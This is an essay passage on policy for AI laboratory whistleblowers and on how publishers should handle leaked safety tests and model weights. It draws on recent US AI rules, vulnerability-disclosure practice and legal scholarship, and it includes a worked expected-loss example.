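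President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is better evidence, because Shadrach had made a specific prediction about classification. In it, Trump asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, and a draft before that would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the final order expressly bars reading it as authorizing compulsory licensing.

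The order made part of the process secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) explains that a classified test of hacking ability determines which models the review covers, and that the NSA's director makes the final decision. Developers without security clearance may not learn how the test works. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the White House declined to disclose even the framework for participating companies. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

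So far, Shadrach has been right about the government's own tests, but there is no public sign that officials have classified the laboratories' weights, algorithms or internal results. The LessWrong commenter gave a reason to expect delay. A company that handles classified work has to get its staff cleared, which takes months, and may have to dismiss some of them, end foreign collaborations and rebuild its offices. Shadrach replied that the government could classify the material first and the security measures could follow. But employees without clearance could not lawfully work with that material in the meantime, and the laboratories employ many foreigners.

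Some state AI laws have survived strong pressure to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill, although the White House and several large technology companies had supported the ban. California passed SB 53 two months later. Congress then considered other ways to override state AI laws but had not done so by November 2026.

Company promises can be easier to change. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models. The company dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor described the change as a way to avoid slowing development. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits Shadrach's claim well, because pausing alone had become a greater disadvantage as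 competition increased, and the company could change the promise without anyone else's consent.

Anthropic announced the change openly, and no law had required the pledge, but a change like this can still affect employees. Suppose an engineer learns that her company is about to train a model without the safeguards it has promised. If she reports this the day before the company drops the promise, she is reporting a broken commitment, but a day later the company can say it is following its policy. The change could also affect her legal protection if the promise was part of the framework that SB 53 requires the company to publish. California makes developers publish and justify material changes within 30 days, but it doesn't stop them from weakening their promises.

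### Four policies for people who receive disclosures

Newspapers, support groups for insiders and document archives need to decide how to handle sensitive material before they receive any. Suppose one of them receives the results of a failed safety test, a laboratory's training code and the weights of its best model while Congress is debating a bill that would make it a crime to publish such results.

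An organisation that **follows current law** would publish the test now if its lawyers approved, and remove it if the bill passed. One that **follows the law it expects** would hold the test back because it thought the bill would pass. One that **publishes regardless of law** would release the whole package. One that **sorts by fixed principles** would classify the contents by what they reveal and what harm they could do, under rules it had already published, and use lawful channels wherever they work. It would remove dangerous details from the test result before publishing it or passing it on, and would not distribute the code or the weights.

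| Policy | Predictability | Risk of abuse | Capture by those exposed | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow current law | Fair until the law changes | Low | High if they can change the law | Low for weights, but true warnings may come too late |
| Follow expected law | Poor | Moderate: a forecast can disguise a preference | Very high: a threat may be enough | Depends on the forecast |
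| Publish regardless of law | High for the material, poor for the source | High | Low | Very high |
| Sort by fixed principles | High if the rules are public | Moderate | Moderate | Low if weights are always excluded |

The advantage of following current law is that lawyers can advise on it, judges can review it, and a source can find out roughly what will happen to her. But the people whose conduct she exposes may be able to change the law. A government that wanted to hide a failed test could classify its own copy of the results. The 2009 order forbids classifying information merely to avoid embarrassment, but an outsider would find that motive hard to prove.

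Trying to anticipate the law makes this problem worse, because officials might be able to keep the test out of the newspaper just by announcing a bill. Forecasts of AI law have also been unreliable. A newspaper that planned for compulsory 90-day reviews in spring 2026 would have been wrong about both the compulsion and the length. Expected changes are useful for planning, such as deciding how much to budget for lawyers, but they are a poor reason to suppress a lawful story.

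Publishing regardless of law protects an organisation from that kind of pressure. The closest well-known example is WikiLeaks, which published large collections of secret government documents. In 2011 it released more than 250,000 American diplomatic cables without redactions, including the names of people who had spoken to diplomats in confidence. American prosecutors later alleged that Russian military intelligence had used WikiLeaks to release emails stolen from Democrats in 2016. Anyone who has a stolen file and wants to harm someone with it can use an organisation that promises to publish everything. If the file contains a frontier model's weights, the organisation cannot undo the release.

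The policy also does not protect the source, who remains subject to the law even if the publisher ignores it. Publishers can also be prosecuted. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose defence information, after five years in a British prison.

Sorting by fixed principles is the best of the four policies for AI disclosures, mainly because it treats the weights differently from the test result. Even if the law changes, a test result can still inform the public without giving anyone a dangerous model. But people have to apply the principles, and an organisation that depends on a laboratory's donations could sort material in the laboratory's favour.

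"Wherever they work" is the hardest part of the policy to apply. MacLean tried two official channels before he went to the press, and both had plainly failed, but other failures are harder to see. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site for sharing software, under the EU's incident-reporting duty. This may have been partly because it was unclear which incidents the duty covers. If an employee tells a regulator about such an incident and hears nothing, she can't tell whether the regulator has ignored her, is still investigating or has decided that the rule doesn't apply.

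### What repeal could cost an employee

An employee can't take back a disclosure when the law changes, although the organisation that receives it can change its policy. She has to estimate her risk before disclosing, including the risk that a legislature will remove her protection while she waits for a court to rule.

Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and has $1 million in company shares. (These figures are invented.) If the company dismisses her and she is out of work for 18 months, she loses $600,000 in pay and the shares, a total of $1.6 million. She puts the chance of dismissal at 50%, so without legal protection her expected loss is $800,000. If the law offers full compensation and she has a 60% chance of winning, her expected loss falls to $320,000.

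Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that the legislature will repeal the protection and apply the repeal to cases already under way. The chance that the protection survives *n* years is 0.85^n, and her expected loss is $800,000 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.85^n).

| Years until a decision | Chance that protection survives | Expected loss if repeal reaches her case | Expected loss if the law at disclosure applies |
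|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | $392,000 | $320,000 |
| 3 | 61% | $505,000 | $320,000 |
| 12 | 14% | $732,000 | $320,000 |

In a three-year case, a guarantee that the law in force on the day of disclosure will apply is worth about $185,000 to the employee. Raising her chance of winning from 60% to 80% without the guarantee would be worth about $98,000. If she had to wait 12 years, about as long as MacLean did, protection without the guarantee would reduce her expected loss by only $68,000.

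A 15% annual risk is probably too high an estimate for the United States, where courts presume that a repeal does not apply to past conduct. Congress could strengthen that presumption by writing the guarantee into the whistleblower bills now before it. A later Congress could still repeal the guarantee, but it would have to do so openly and explain why it was removing protection from people who had relied on it. Companies could similarly promise their staff by contract that a weaker internal policy would apply only to disclosures made after the change.

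The guarantee gives the engineer no more protection than the law it preserves. Lawyers who represent whistleblowers complain in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* that SB 53 does not expressly authorise compensation for economic harm. If the engineer could recover nothing under SB 53, preserving it would not reduce her financial loss, although other California laws might help her.

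### Disclosure with a deadline

Security researchers have a tested way to combine private warnings with eventual publicity. They tell a software maker about a flaw and give it a deadline before they publish. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If criminals are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days.

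A fixed deadline gives the researcher a rule to follow when the software maker asks for more time or threatens to sue. Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. The team did not run an experiment, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that public disclosure made a software maker almost two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

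A support group could handle a failed safety test similarly. It would first tell the company or a regulator, and set a date after which it might go to another authority or publish a summary. The date would depend on how soon the danger might occur. Ninety days would have been far too long for MacLean, whose employer was about to leave flights unguarded during a hijacking alert.

The comparison with software flaws fails for model weights, because nobody can fix every copy of a leaked model. A disclosure deadline should therefore never trigger the release of weights. Some dangerous test details may also need to stay private permanently, because no company can protect people from a new virus by issuing a software update.

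Companies also have a reason to welcome reports of software flaws, which help them repair their products. But a laboratory that has deliberately concealed a test may use a private warning to find the source, destroy records or ask a court to block publication. In such a case, it makes sense to skip the private warning and begin with an official who can order the laboratory to preserve its records.

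Even this well-established practice depends partly on official tolerance. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring computer hacking charges over good-faith security research. Researchers had wanted this assurance for years, but because it is a policy rather than a law, a later attorney general could withdraw it.

### Who tolerates leaks, and who may judge them

David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia University, offers a subtler account of incentives than Shadrach's. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), he asks why American officials constantly denounce leaks but had prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaking to the press in almost a century. Prosecutions are rare partly because sources are hard to identify and trials can reveal more secrets. But Pozen also argues that the executive branch benefits from leaks, which senior officials use to test proposals, influence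 foreign governments and defend their own decisions.

Officials also "plant" information without admitting that they have approved it. If only approved information reached the press, readers would discount it as propaganda. Tolerating some real leaks keeps the planted ones credible. On this account, the government may prefer a harsh law that it seldom uses, so a lack of enforcement doesn't necessarily mean that somebody's incentives have undermined the law.

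This tolerance offers little protection to an engineer at a laboratory. Pozen's argument applies best to senior officials with information that their colleagues also want to discuss, and the engineer has no such role in government. Officials can also stop tolerating leaks without a new law. The Obama administration brought more prosecutions for leaks to the press than all its predecessors combined. A policy that relies on the authorities ignoring leaks would expose sources to the kind of sudden change that Shadrach worries about.

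In *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (2014), the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler proposed a legal defence for leakers that would not depend on leniency from officials. Defendants would have to show that they reasonably believed the disclosure exposed a substantial violation of law, or substantial systemic error, incompetence or misconduct. They would also need to have taken care to avoid serious and specific harm, and chosen a channel likely to bring the matter to public attention.

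Benkler had national security officials in mind, but a legislature could adapt his test for AI laboratories. An employee who gave a journalist a redacted report of a concealed test could plausibly pass it, but someone who uploaded the weights would almost certainly fail because she would have done nothing to limit the harm. Congress could apply the defence to past disclosures, since the ban on retroactive criminal law does not stop it from treating defendants more leniently.

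No legislature has adopted Benkler's defence, and a source who relied on it would not know whether it protected her until a jury had decided. She would still need a lawyer, and might lose her job whatever the verdict. The defence is therefore useful as a last protection, but it does not replace reliable channels for disclosing risks.

Rahul Sagar, a political theorist, doubts that leakers and journalists have the authority to make these decisions. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) he argues that they may know only some of the facts, may have private motives and don't answer to voters if they are wrong. He also accepts that courts and legislators often cannot detect official wrongdoing, because officials control the information those bodies receive. An unauthorised disclosure may then be the only way for the public to find out.

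Sagar would judge such a disclosure by whether it shows real wrongdoing, rests on strong evidence, avoids disproportionate harm and reveals no more than necessary. He would also want the source to identify herself so that others could examine her motives. This is a lot to ask, since several laboratory employees have lost their jobs during disputes over disclosures. A newspaper could partly meet this condition by learning the source's identity and checking her motives and evidence, while keeping her name from the public. Readers would then have to trust the newspaper's judgement, which is part of what worries Sagar.

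### Rules that can survive a change in the law

An organisation that receives disclosures should publish its sorting rules before anyone sends it material. The rules should exclude weights, whatever the source's motive, and list the kinds of safety information the organisation will consider. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) makes a similar recommendation to the government. The technical thresholds in export rules for encryption and computer hardware were long public, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. An organisation could likewise explain its criteria without revealing anything about its sources.

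Published rules can become outdated. A test result that seems harmless now might help an attacker once better models are available, and sources could learn to describe training secrets as safety information. The organisation will have to revise its rules, but it should announce each change in advance and apply it only to later disclosures, unless an immediate danger to life requires an exception. This would make it harder for a laboratory or donor to suppress an embarrassing document by getting the rules changed.

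Each lawful channel should have a deadline for responding and a named alternative, preferably one with different interests. If a federal agency missed its deadline, for instance, the employee could go to a state attorney general or a member of Congress. Because serious investigations can take longer than most deadlines allow, the agency could be allowed to extend the deadline by confirming that it had begun work and saying when it expected to finish. Unlimited extensions, however, could leave the employee waiting indefinitely.

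Outsiders should also review the organisation's decisions afterwards, including decisions not to publish. The reviewers could be retired judges, security specialists and former laboratory staff with no current financial ties to the companies. This would partly answer Sagar, though voters would not have chosen the reviewers either. Every additional person who sees a document might reveal the source, so the reviewers should normally see a redacted record.

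None of these rules permits an organisation to break the law. If Congress made it a crime to publish any laboratory's safety tests, a newspaper that followed fixed principles would still have to choose between silence and prosecution. It could challenge the law in court and send its evidence to any official who could still lawfully receive it. If the courts upheld the law and no official would act, the editors could use their principles to understand why the test result mattered, but they would still have to decide whether to print it and accept the punishment.
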